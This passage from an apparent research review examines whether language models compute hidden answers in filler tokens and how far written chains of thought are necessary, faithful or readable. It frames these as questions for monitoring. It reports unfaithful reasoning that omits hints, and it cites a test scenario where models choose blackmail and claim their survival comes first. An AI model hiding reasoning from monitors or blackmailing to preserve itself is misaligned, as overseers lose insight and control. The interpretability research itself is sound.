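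Moving the filler before the question is a better test, because the prompt contains the same tokens but the filler tokens can't attend to the question. Filler placed there raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score by only 1.6 points, compared with 8.9 points when it came after the question, and lowered its nested arithmetic score by 1.6 points. Brauer and colleagues saw no gain from filler placed before the question. We would expect these results if the model uses the filler positions to work on the problem. They aren't conclusive, because filler after the question also separates the question from the answer, which could itself affect the score.

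In some cases filler clearly does act as a cue. Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler. With animal names as filler it solved none, because it abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. Fibonacci numbers as filler raised its score by 1.5 points. The amount of computation was about the same with both fillers, so it can't explain a difference like that.

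The result hardest for the width account to explain comes from Qwen3-235B. Without examples in the prompt, counting raised its multiplication score from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then changed the attention mask so that the filler positions couldn't attend to anything before the filler, including the question. The model still scored 60.7%, even though those positions could no longer compute anything from the numbers in the problem. They suggest that the filler may have shifted the model's attention or moved the answer to a more favorable position.

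That experiment covers one model on one task, where filler adds less than 4 points. It doesn't show that the larger gains in Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek V3 have the same cause. Brauer and colleagues found direct evidence against that explanation for DeepSeek V3, because they could change its answers by swapping cached keys and values at the filler positions alone. Still, the experiment shows that a gain from filler doesn't by itself prove hidden work on the problem.

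### Where in the network the gain arises

To locate the effect, Baherwani and colleagues compared two kinds of filler on the variable-counting task. Animal names helped Qwen3-235B a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. They ran the model on Fibonacci filler but, at one layer, replaced the hidden states at the filler positions with those from a run on animal names. They then measured how much this closed the gap between the two scores.

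| Layer (of 94) | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap closed | 95% | 114% | 79% | 54% | 40% | −13% | −6% |

They conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers, but the first figures are weak evidence for that. At layer 0 a hidden state is little more than the token's embedding, so replacing the states there is nearly the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, and that swap would necessarily close the gap.

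The decline at higher layers is more informative. From layer 70 on, the better hidden states no longer help, presumably because later positions have already received the useful information from the filler at lower layers. This roughly agrees with Csordás and colleagues' finding that later positions make little use of what the upper half of a network computes.

Replacing the states at a single filler position had no effect, so the benefit is spread across the filler positions. The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty tokens of animal names followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the gain, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

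A third experiment used a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the hidden states, averaged over the filler. At layer 75, the classifier was right 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. Without filler, it was right 56% of the time at that layer, but its accuracy varied between 41% and 57% across the tested layers above the lowest, so only the larger differences are informative. Even accurate predictions show only that the hidden states contain information about the answer, which the model may not use.

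### Smaller models

In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) found gains in much smaller models, with no solved examples in the prompt. They inserted 16 to 8,192 copies of a single character, such as a space, a period or a line break, just before "Answer:" in two multiple-choice tests. The largest gain was 12.4 points, in SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. With spaces as filler, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 78.6% to 81.1% on the science test ARC. Gemma 3 4B mostly got worse, and the two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, hardly changed.

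Jang and colleagues take this as a sign that filler makes up for a small model's limited capacity. But several models of intermediate size gained little or nothing from filler, so it would be odd if it worked in a 1.7-billion-parameter model for the same reason as in Opus 4.5. SmolLM2 started from 42.7% on a test where guessing gives about 25%, and a model that weak may have trouble with the format of the question. Jang and colleagues compared filler before and after the word "Answer:", but they didn't test it before the question, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations. Their math results don't settle it either, because the prompts already contained a written solution.

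Too much filler sharply reduced accuracy. Llama scored 81.1% on ARC with 512 spaces, but 71.8% with 1,024 and 25.7% with 2,048, close to guessing. Long runs of identical characters are rare in training text, and the models seem unable to handle them. Pfau and colleagues therefore had reason to worry that large models would need a prohibitive amount of filler, but where gains appear, they come with a few hundred tokens or fewer.

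Jang and colleagues also tested saved versions of OLMo 2 13B from different points in its training to see when filler starts to help. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks lowered the model's ARC score. The line breaks began to help slightly only near the end of pretraining. After the model had learned to follow instructions, they raised the score by about one point. Nobody trained OLMo 2 to use filler, so the small benefit came from ordinary training.

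Training models to use filler has been less successful. Baherwani and colleagues let Qwen3-235B choose its own filler and rewarded it for correct answers. On multiplication, it soon settled on colors, fruits and the NATO alphabet ("alpha, bravo, charlie"), but the training produced no advantage from filler that persisted at test time.

### More hops at the same depth

Filler doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations in Brauer and colleagues' test, even though they look like a case where filler shouldn't help, because each number the model computes depends on the one before. With ab = 51, for example, it has to compute 102, then 81, then 243, then 164.

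This doesn't conflict with the depth limit, because DeepSeek V3 already solved 31% of these problems without filler. Unless it was guessing or had some shortcut, the whole chain must fit into a single pass, but the model couldn't complete it reliably. Brauer and colleagues' readings of the hidden states also suggest this. With filler, the intermediate numbers appear in the same order up through the layers as without it, but are spread over more positions.

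A small improvement at each step can add up to a large one at the end. Suppose the three hops in a three-hop question succeed or fail independently, each with the same probability $q$. Then

$$q^3 = 0.18 \Rightarrow q \approx 0.56, \qquad q^3 = 0.34 \Rightarrow q \approx 0.70$$

If hops succeeded independently, filler could nearly double Gemini 3 Pro's score by raising the success rate of each hop from 56% to 70%. Real hops probably aren't independent, but the example shows that a model can become more accurate on a chain of hops without computing a longer chain.

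Extra positions could make a hop more reliable. Several can look up the same fact, so the answer doesn't depend on one attempt. They can also look up different facts, so one position doesn't have to hold everything at once. For the question about Haryana, some positions could retrieve the last letters of several Indian cities before the model has worked out which city it needs. This would save layers in the same way as testing every possible divisor at once, but no experiment has shown that models do it.

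Saving layers matters because a model can retrieve a fact at too late a layer to use it. If it identifies the capital at layer 40, but the layers that retrieve spellings all come earlier, the second hop fails even though the network has layers left. *Reading Between the Dots* cites supporting evidence from Biran and colleagues, who corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers on two-hop questions by copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones. Filler can't move a result back in this way, so it can only help by letting the model reach the first result at an earlier layer.

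Many models fail at two-hop questions even when they have more than enough layers to answer them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on invented facts, including GPT-4o, couldn't combine two of those facts without written reasoning, but could sometimes combine one with a fact learned in ordinary training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler test. Three sentences give people's birth years, three more link people born in the same year, and the seventh asks a question that requires combining one sentence of each kind. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50% right where guessing gives 33.3%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. A model of that size should have enough layers for two lookups, so the obstacle is more likely to be what it has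 learned than its depth.

The path count also predicts that fixed filler should work equally well whether the model generates it or receives it. Opus 4.5 scored 82.0% on multiplication when it generated the word "pause" and 80.7% when the researchers inserted it. On nested arithmetic, it scored 53.5% and 52.5%. Baherwani and colleagues call generation the most effective setting, but the standard errors are 1.2 and 1.6 points, so these differences could easily be chance.

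None of these experiments tests the depth limit, because none uses a task known to need more dependent steps than the model's layers can perform.

### How long a task fits without written reasoning

Problems that were hard for Opus 4.5 without written reasoning are too easy for some newer models. Without filler, GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic problems and 98.5% of their multiplications. However, its interface didn't allow the researchers to insert the start of the answer, so easier problems may have inflated these scores.

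Another measure of this ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, between 8 minutes and an hour when it can't write out its reasoning, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because it combines several methods that the post describes as flawed, and a reliable measurement would need longer tasks than the existing ones.

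Human time is also a poor measure of serial depth. A person multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper works out the 16 digit products one after another, while a transformer can work on them in parallel. A person may spend ten minutes looking up a fact that a model recalls in a few layers. A half-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that Astra performs half an hour's worth of dependent steps in one pass.

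For monitoring, how long a task would take a person may matter more than the depth of the computation. Korbak and colleagues gave no figure for how long a serial computation can get before some of it must appear in the text. If the estimate for Astra is even roughly right, the model can do a lot of work that would take a person 15 minutes without any of it being visible to someone who reads only the output.

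## What happens when the written reasoning is erased, shuffled or replaced

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still rely on its reasoning when it does write. To test this, researchers change a model's finished chain of thought and see what happens to the answer. Debate over these experiments often conflates three properties. A chain is necessary if its content affects the answer. It is faithful if it includes the considerations that led the model to its answer. It is readable if a person can follow it.

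Erasing a chain of reasoning tests only whether it is necessary for the answer, not whether it is faithful or readable. Suppose a multiple-choice chemistry question mentions that a professor thinks the answer is B. The model writes a page of plausible chemistry with one bad step, never mentions the professor, and answers B. When we delete the page, it answers D. This chain is necessary and readable, but not faithful. Now suppose a model multiplies permutations and writes each running product as a made-up word, such as "dax" or "wug". Its answer depends on those words, and each one is the result that the next step uses, so the chain is necessary and faithful, but nobody can follow it without the dictionary.

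### Erasing running products

The cleanest erasing experiments use the A5 word problem, for which theory predicts the accuracy of a shallow computation. He et al. trained four-layer transformers from scratch to write the running product after each permutation in a list. With this chain of products, the models got every answer right on lists of 8 to 128 permutations. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

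Reinforcement learning did not remove the models' dependence on the chain. Some models received only part of the training on chains, then continued with rewards only for correct final answers, so their training no longer required the chain. They reached 71% to 80% with it and stayed at chance without it.

Models also fell to chance on problems that don't need a chain. Adding numbers modulo 60 has a shallow solution, which a four-layer model learned without a chain when it was given the running total as a label at every position. A model trained with a chain still dropped to chance when its chain was erased. Erasing the chain therefore shows only whether a particular model relies on it. The theorem, together with the conjecture it assumes, implies that A5 problems need a chain at long lengths; the drop in accuracy does not.

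In a single pass over long lists of A5 permutations, the models trained without chains kept the running product correct for about 8 permutations with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight. That is far more than one multiplication per layer, so the models must combine permutations in groups, perhaps in a way similar to the doubling trick.

Models trained to write shorter chains, with only every second or fourth product, stayed at chance, probably because training without the intermediate labels never found the solution. A four-layer model can multiply 30 permutations in one pass, so it surely has enough layers to multiply two. He and colleagues instead take the result to mean that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input, but a chain with half the products also grows with the input.

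They also gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a version of the problem in words. An object has 60 named orientations, and the prompt gives a lookup table for each rotation. With chains of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight. With filler in place of the chain, no model scored above 3%. These models have dozens of layers, which should be enough for four lookups. Erasing the chain also reduced accuracy just as much on the clock problem, where the researchers had expected almost no effect. So the models seem to solve all these problems by working through the list in writing, and seem unable to use another method.

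### Contest math

He and colleagues ran similar tests on four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME, a harder contest for American high-school students. After changing the chain, they closed the reasoning block, started the answer themselves, and prevented the model from opening another reasoning block.

Replacing the chain with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. For the largest, Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell by 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Without the chain, the models still answered 13% to 33% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, and the largest model did best. For the problems they got right, one forward pass per answer token was apparently enough.

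When the researchers kept only the beginning of the chain, accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the right answer. These are the figures for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024:

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Right answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| first 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| first 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| first 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

So when forced to answer, the model seems mostly to give a result already in the text, and rarely to finish an incomplete solution. The match is slightly imprecise because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, which can appear in a long text by chance.

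Shuffling the sentences of the full chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark. Shuffling the tokens did about as much harm as removing the chain, with accuracy falling to 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500.

### Why the order of a finished chain can stop mattering

The sentence-shuffle result is compatible with serial reasoning. Consider the chain "17 × 24 = 408. 408 − 39 = 369. 369 ÷ 3 = 123. So the answer is 123." The model couldn't write the second sentence without having 408, or the third without 369. Once all four sentences exist, reordering them leaves "So the answer is 123" intact. The final pass only has to find the answer there, which attention can do in a few layers. Shuffling the tokens separates "123" from "answer" and, if the model splits numbers into digits, breaks up the number too.

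The shuffle happens after the model has finished its serial computation, so it tests how the model reads a chain, not how it produced one. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found the same tolerance for shuffling in three open models and suggest that models might be able to generate reasoning steps in parallel. That doesn't follow, because being able to read the steps in any order doesn't make it possible to compute 369 before 408.

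The effect of shuffling depends on the task. The paper's abstract reports that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point. That holds for AIME 2025, but on CodeElo, a set of programming problems, OLMo-3.1-32B fell from 55.9% to 46.3%. Shuffling all the words left the same model at 77.7% on AIME, compared with 78.0% for the intact chain, but at 0.25% on CodeElo. Word shuffling leaves an AIME answer intact because it is a single number, but a model can't easily recover a long program it drafted in its chain once the words are out of order.

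Chen and colleagues also found that hiding all the digits in a math chain reduced accuracy to zero, while hiding all the letters raised it by 4.7 points. The hidden digits included the final answer, so we can't infer from this how much the intermediate numbers matter when the answer is left visible.

### Cutting chains short and planting errors

Tests of this kind go back to Lanham and colleagues, who used the 175-billion-parameter chat model from their filler experiment. They cut each chain of reasoning short after each sentence in turn and checked whether the model gave the same answer as with the full text. How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied by task. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three easy science tests, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems in AQuA.

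A model can rely on a chain without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the model's answers depended on the chain more than they did on any other test except AQuA, but the chain improved accuracy by only one point.

Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of a population owns a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options didn't include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%, which was also wrong. The ranking of tasks was almost the same as with the shortened chains.

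Newer reasoning models often notice such mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut the chains of nine open models at five points, made one of seven kinds of edit, and let each model continue its own chain eight times. The edits included a wrong step, a made-up theorem, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. The models usually still got the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations. One model wrote "Wait, hold on" after a paragraph about slavery in the middle of a number puzzle, then went back to the puzzle.

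The content of the chain may still matter despite these results, because the models could keep writing after the edit and often wrote more. With the Wikipedia paragraph, QwQ-32B's chains grew by 167%, and those of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, grew by 665%. A model that reworks a bad step in new text still uses generated tokens for the computation. Most of the original chain also stayed in place when the edit came late.

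Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on AIME problems without supplying any reasoning. It solved 46.3% when it could write freely before answering and none when it had to answer immediately. Letting a model continue writing tests whether it can recover, while forcing an immediate answer tests what it can get from the text it already has.

The robustness results also come from a favorable set of problems, because von Recum and colleagues used only those that all nine models had already solved. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report in *Fragile Thoughts* that the small models among the 13 they tested lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy when math errors were planted.

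### When the edit does the damage

In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. In ordinary chains of reasoning, about 15% of sentences express doubt about what came before. After a paraphrase into confident prose, the models continued in the same tone, and the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 8%. Three of the models also wrote chains about 60% shorter. The paraphrase removed no information about the problem, but its style apparently made the models check their work less.

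The main weakness of editing tests is that an edited chain of reasoning can be unlike anything the model saw in training. If accuracy falls, the model may have lost a result it needed, or it may handle unfamiliar text badly.

He et al. illustrate this with two hand-built models that write identical chains, each ending in many copies of the answer. One model outputs the most common token in its chain. The other first checks whether the chain has its usual form, and outputs a fixed guess if it doesn't. When the tokens are shuffled, the token-counting model stays at 100% accuracy and the form-checking model drops to chance, even though both chains still contain the answer. They conclude that we can learn about the chain from a drop in accuracy only if the edit removes all of the chain's content.

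Erasing the written reasoning can also exaggerate the effect of losing its content. Filler, random tokens, a repeated question and an empty chain all remove the same content, yet accuracy on the math benchmarks differed by up to 11 points between them. Strange text can itself do a lot of harm. On MATH-500, a Qwen3-8B model given further reinforcement learning scored 78% with its chain, 27% with an empty chain and 8% with the chain's tokens shuffled. Lost computation can't explain the 19-point gap between the empty and shuffled chains, because an empty chain contains no computation.

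Edits can also understate the importance of a chain. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took a scenario in which models often decide to blackmail someone and inserted sentences meant to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains had little effect. Similar sentences that the model itself had generated at that point changed its decision much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Models seem to ignore or quickly override inserted text that doesn't fit their own reasoning.

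### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used the same idea to find the most important sentences in a chain. They had the model continue 100 times from the start of each sentence and looked at the continuations that replaced it with a sentence of different meaning. They counted the original sentence as important if the final answers changed a lot. Sentences that made a plan, expressed uncertainty or went back on an earlier step mattered most.

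When the researchers used the older method, stopping the model after each sentence and forcing an answer, calculations had the largest effect instead. One of their problems shows why both results make sense. It asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model initially moves toward 20, since five digits at four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. A sentence that proposes checking the leading digit can determine whether the model reaches 19. The calculation that carries out the check is just as necessary, but it almost certainly follows once the check is proposed, so resampling makes it look unimportant.

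The sample was small, with 20 chains from one 14-billion-parameter model on ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On easier problems, fewer sentences could change the outcome.

### Reasons the chain leaves out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) are often cited as evidence that written reasoning plays no part in producing the answer. Macar and colleagues cite both for the finding that written reasoning can omit information that affected the answer. For example, a hint in the prompt can make a model more likely to choose an option even when its reasoning never mentions the hint.

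How often written reasoning is rated faithful varies widely with the model and the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), hints influenced the answers of 12 reasoning models in 10,276 cases, and an AI judge rated the written reasoning as faithful in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the rate was 56.9% under the main judge and 80.2% under a second scoring method.

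A chain that omits the hint is evidence against faithfulness, but the answer may still depend on the chain. The hint may affect what the model writes, and that text may then affect the answer. Macar and colleagues tested this on 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor supposedly favored a wrong option. For each question, they took a chain that ended in that option without mentioning the professor. They removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of the chain, and let it continue 100 times.

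Although the model could no longer see the hint, it chose the professor's answer more often as the researchers included more of the chain. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in chains written when the model had seen a hint, so part of the effect may be that the model checked itself less. The researchers had also picked chains that ended in the wrong option, and such chains would probably push a model toward that option wherever they came from. Even so, that would mean the answer depends on the chain's content, which seemed to be ruled out by the chain's failure to mention the hint.

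Conversely, a chain can include a reason that has little effect. In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. When Macar and colleagues resampled until no such sentence appeared anywhere in the chain, the decisions hardly changed. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

Some chains of thought are written after the model has already made its decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) sampled answers from successive points in several models' chains as they decided whether to comply with a request, and concluded that the reasoning was largely rationalization. Thinking still shifted the balance between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but it did not consistently reduce both errors in any model. The contrast with contest math is plausible, since a single forward pass may be enough to recognize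 a harmful request but is rarely enough to solve an AIME problem.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, changed the reasoning before training. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores promising cells first, before giving the path. For a second group of models, the researchers swapped the traces between problems, so each maze came with its correct path and a trace from a different maze.

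| Training mazes | Trace in training | Accuracy on the same kind of maze | Accuracy on open, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridors without loops | none | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| corridors without loops | from the same maze | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| corridors without loops | from another maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| random walls | from the same maze | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| random walls | from another maze | 89.1% | 95.4% |

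Models trained on irrelevant traces did at least as well as those trained on relevant ones, and far better than those trained without traces. Even the models trained on relevant traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid search. Reinforcement learning made this more common in the model trained on mazes with random walls. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. One wrong operation makes a whole trace invalid, which is a strict standard, but the traces were clearly becoming a worse description of how the model found its path.

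Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of traces doesn't come from the meaning people see in them. That seems right for these models, but it doesn't make the content of every chain irrelevant. Attending to the maze doesn't help a model trained on swapped traces predict the next trace token, so the trace it writes is probably close to filler. The trace still provides thousands of positions after the maze where the model can work on the path in parallel, and parallel methods handle pathfinding well. The model then writes the path itself one token at a time, which adds serial depth. Training on search traces may also have taught it something about mazes in general. A model trained on the right traces has a harder task, because it has to carry out a search of hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

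Pasting the same fixed trace after every maze would test this explanation. If the swapped traces act as filler, those models' accuracy should stay about the same. The reasoning models that He and colleagues tested on MATH-500 lost more than 50 points when filler replaced their chains.

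## What hidden states and cached values show about where the work is done

Editing a chain of thought can show that the answer depends on the text, but not which positions and layers did the computation. Researchers investigate that mainly by decoding the hidden states and cached keys and values, replacing them, or blocking attention to them. Only the last two methods can show causation.

### Decoding, replacing and blocking

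Suppose we ask a model to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died, with ten dots between the question and the answer. Mozart died at 35, so the answer is 128. We want to know whether the model uses the dots to recall Mozart's age at death.

One option is to decode the hidden state at a dot. A common decoder, called the logit lens, takes the step that normally turns the top layer's output into token probabilities and applies it to a lower layer:

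$$p_t^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_t^{l})\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. If "35" gets the highest score, the hidden state contains that number, but later positions may never use it. Some decoders can also compute part of the answer themselves. For example, a powerful classifier trained to predict the answer might find 35 and 93 in the hidden state and learn to add them.

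To test whether the model uses the information, we can run it on a second question, the age at which Kierkegaard died plus 93, and copy the keys and values at the dots from that run into the Mozart run. Kierkegaard died at 42, so if the answer moves from 128 toward 135, the model is using what the dots contain about the person.

We can also block attention between chosen positions by setting their attention scores to $-\infty$, as the causal mask does for later positions. If the answer changes, the model needed that connection, but not necessarily for the information we meant to remove. A shift toward a specific answer we predicted, such as 135, is therefore better evidence than a change to any other answer. If the answer stays the same, the information may have taken another route.

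### What DeepSeek V3 holds at the dots

*Reading Between the Dots* decoded and replaced states in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the two models whose accuracy on letter questions, equations and sums of recalled facts rose with filler. The experiments measured attention but didn't block it.

Without filler, the position that produces DeepSeek V3's answer attended most to the question at layer 40 of about 60, where the question received 15.8% of its attention. Most of the rest went to the instructions and solved examples. With filler dots, the question's share at that layer fell to 3–4%, while the dots received 13% when there were ten and 18% when there were a hundred. The dots attended to the question and to earlier dots. This suggests that information passes from the question through the dots to the answer, but a large attention weight doesn't prove that the value it multiplies affects the answer.

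The logit lens gives an idea of what the dots might pass on. The table covers the 244 questions, out of 1,000 asking for the sum of two atomic numbers, that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots. It shows where the logit lens most often ranked the right number above all other numbers.

| Number | Best position and layer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| first atomic number | the label "Filler:" before the dots, layer 50 | 79% |
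| second atomic number | one of the dots, layer 51 | 58% |
| their sum | the answer position, layer 59 | 89% |

This order fits the paths through the grid because the sum appears above and to the right of the two numbers it depends on. The layer numbers are harder to interpret, because a hidden state may contain a number well before the final matrix can decode it. Csordás and colleagues found that later positions make little use of the upper half of a Llama model. If DeepSeek V3 works similarly, it must compute the two numbers well below layer 50.

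When DeepSeek V3 got the sum wrong, the two atomic numbers were the highest-scoring numbers at the filler positions 55% of the time, compared with 34% when it got the sum right. The sum was among the top two in 22% of right answers but only 2% of wrong ones. Part of the first difference arises because a missing sum leaves more room in the top two for the atomic numbers. Still, the model seems to recall the atomic numbers and then fail to add them. With capital cities, the city's name was harder to find when the answer was wrong, so some of those failures probably happen at the recall step.

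Brauer and colleagues also tested whether someone who doesn't know the hidden values could recover them. They combined the logit lens readings from all filler positions in the upper half of the network, subtracted what was common to all questions, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, Claude Sonnet. Its top two guesses included the hidden values for 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model.

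On the sums of two atomic numbers, much of this success came from the non-numeric tokens in the lists. Sonnet found both numbers 82% of the time with DeepSeek V3's full lists, but only 36% of the time with just the numeric tokens. When the researchers replaced the two right numbers in the full lists with random ones, Sonnet still found both 39% of the time, presumably because the lists contained element names and it could supply their atomic numbers, such as 5 for boron. DeepSeek V3 could have copied those names from the question, so they don't show that it had recalled the atomic numbers. The equations avoid this problem because their variable names are meaningless and their numbers are random. For the equations, the lens alone put the middle value of the calculation among the top two numbers 82% of the time, and using Sonnet didn't improve on that.

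When the model writes out its solution to the equations, each value becomes readable just before the model writes it, rather than across many positions at once as with filler dots. This comparison comes from averaged plots of one task, but we would expect this difference if written tokens restart the computation at the first layer and dots don't.

### Swapping the dots between questions

To test whether these values affect the answer, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that differed in one value. They ran DeepSeek V3 on both questions and copied the cache at the filler positions from one run (the donor) into the other. They then checked how far the donor's answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The top-ranked token is the model's answer.

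| What differs between the questions | Filler positions replaced | Donor answer's rank before | Places gained | Model gives donor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the one recalled fact | all (100 dots) | 96 | 85 | 13% |
| a computed value in the equations | all (100 dots) | 236 | 221 | 6.4% |
| the first of two recalled facts | all 53 | 88 | 70 | 7.4% |
| the first of two recalled facts | the 12 where it is readable | 88 | 65 | 4.4% |
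| the first of two recalled facts | the other 41 | 88 | 12 | 0% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. Replacing 12 positions has nearly the full effect, while replacing the other 41 has little. General disruption can't easily explain this, because it shouldn't shift the model toward the donor's answer in particular, and it should increase with the number of positions replaced. The logit lens had identified these 12 positions in advance, so at least here, the model used the information the lens decoded.

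But the model usually didn't switch to the donor's answer. The answer position can still attend to the original question, and on the one-fact task the model was right 54% of the time without any filler. So the dots contribute to the answer but aren't its only source. The swaps also replaced keys and values at every layer, so they don't show which layer did the computation.

The pattern also appears in Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing. With its written reasoning switched off, filler raised its score on the equations from 31% to 46%. When it produced the filler itself, 25 dots raised the score from 28.7% to 39.2%, and counting to 25 raised it to 45.8%. The researchers excluded about 29% of its attempts because they didn't follow the filler format. This may have changed the mix of problems, so these figures are a little less reliable.

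### Whether earlier positions work ahead

If a dot's hidden state contains an atomic number, the model has computed something there that it doesn't need to predict the next dot. Training allows this because later tokens attend to earlier positions, so their prediction errors also adjust how the model computes the hidden states at those positions.

But a hidden state can be useful later without any such preparation. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a hidden state helps later. In "pre-caching", the model computes something for future tokens that it doesn't need now. With "breadcrumbs", it computes what it needs for the next token, and the result happens to help later too. In a novel, for instance, working out who is speaking helps predict both the next word and words ten lines further on.

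To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which a token's prediction error can't adjust the hidden states of earlier positions. These models can still attend to earlier positions, but training doesn't reward them for preparing information there for later tokens. The more pre-caching matters, the worse a myopic model should do compared with an ordinary one.

They first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position $n$, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is either 0 or 1, and has to output

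$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the model repeats $x_n$. When it is on, the model needs the sines of the ten previous numbers. A two-layer model can do this if each position computes the sine of its own number in the first layer and the second layer adds them up. Computing all ten sines in one layer at the last position is much harder.

With ordinary training, the model learned the easy method. A linear decoder could read the sine of each number from the hidden state after the first layer, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, about 90% of the sines are never used, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. The decoder can't have computed the sines, because the numbers have almost no linear relation to them. The ordinary model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

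The result was different for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design and measured their cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.28 |
| myopic | 3.40 |
| no access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. So at this model size, nearly all the benefit of earlier hidden states comes from breadcrumbs.

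The gap grew with model size in fine-tuned Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so some of the gap may come from disrupting what they had learned. The training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which left little later text to prepare for. Much larger models trained on long documents could behave quite differently.

In a test directly relevant to filler, the models multiplied numbers of up to five digits, written in reverse and padded with zeros. When the numbers were padded to ten digits instead of five, the ordinary model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%. Predicting the next padding zero is easy, so only errors at later positions can train a model to do useful work at the zeros. Wu and colleagues think the longer input also made it harder for the myopic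 model to attend to the right digits.

This may partly explain how large language models learn to use dots without anyone labeling the steps. Ordinary text has many tokens that are easy to predict, and errors on later tokens can train the model to use those positions for computation other than predicting the next token.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a clear case of working ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model therefore uses the planned word, but this isn't purely pre-caching in Wu and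 colleagues' sense, because the planned word also helps the model predict the words leading up to it.

### When the first fact comes too late

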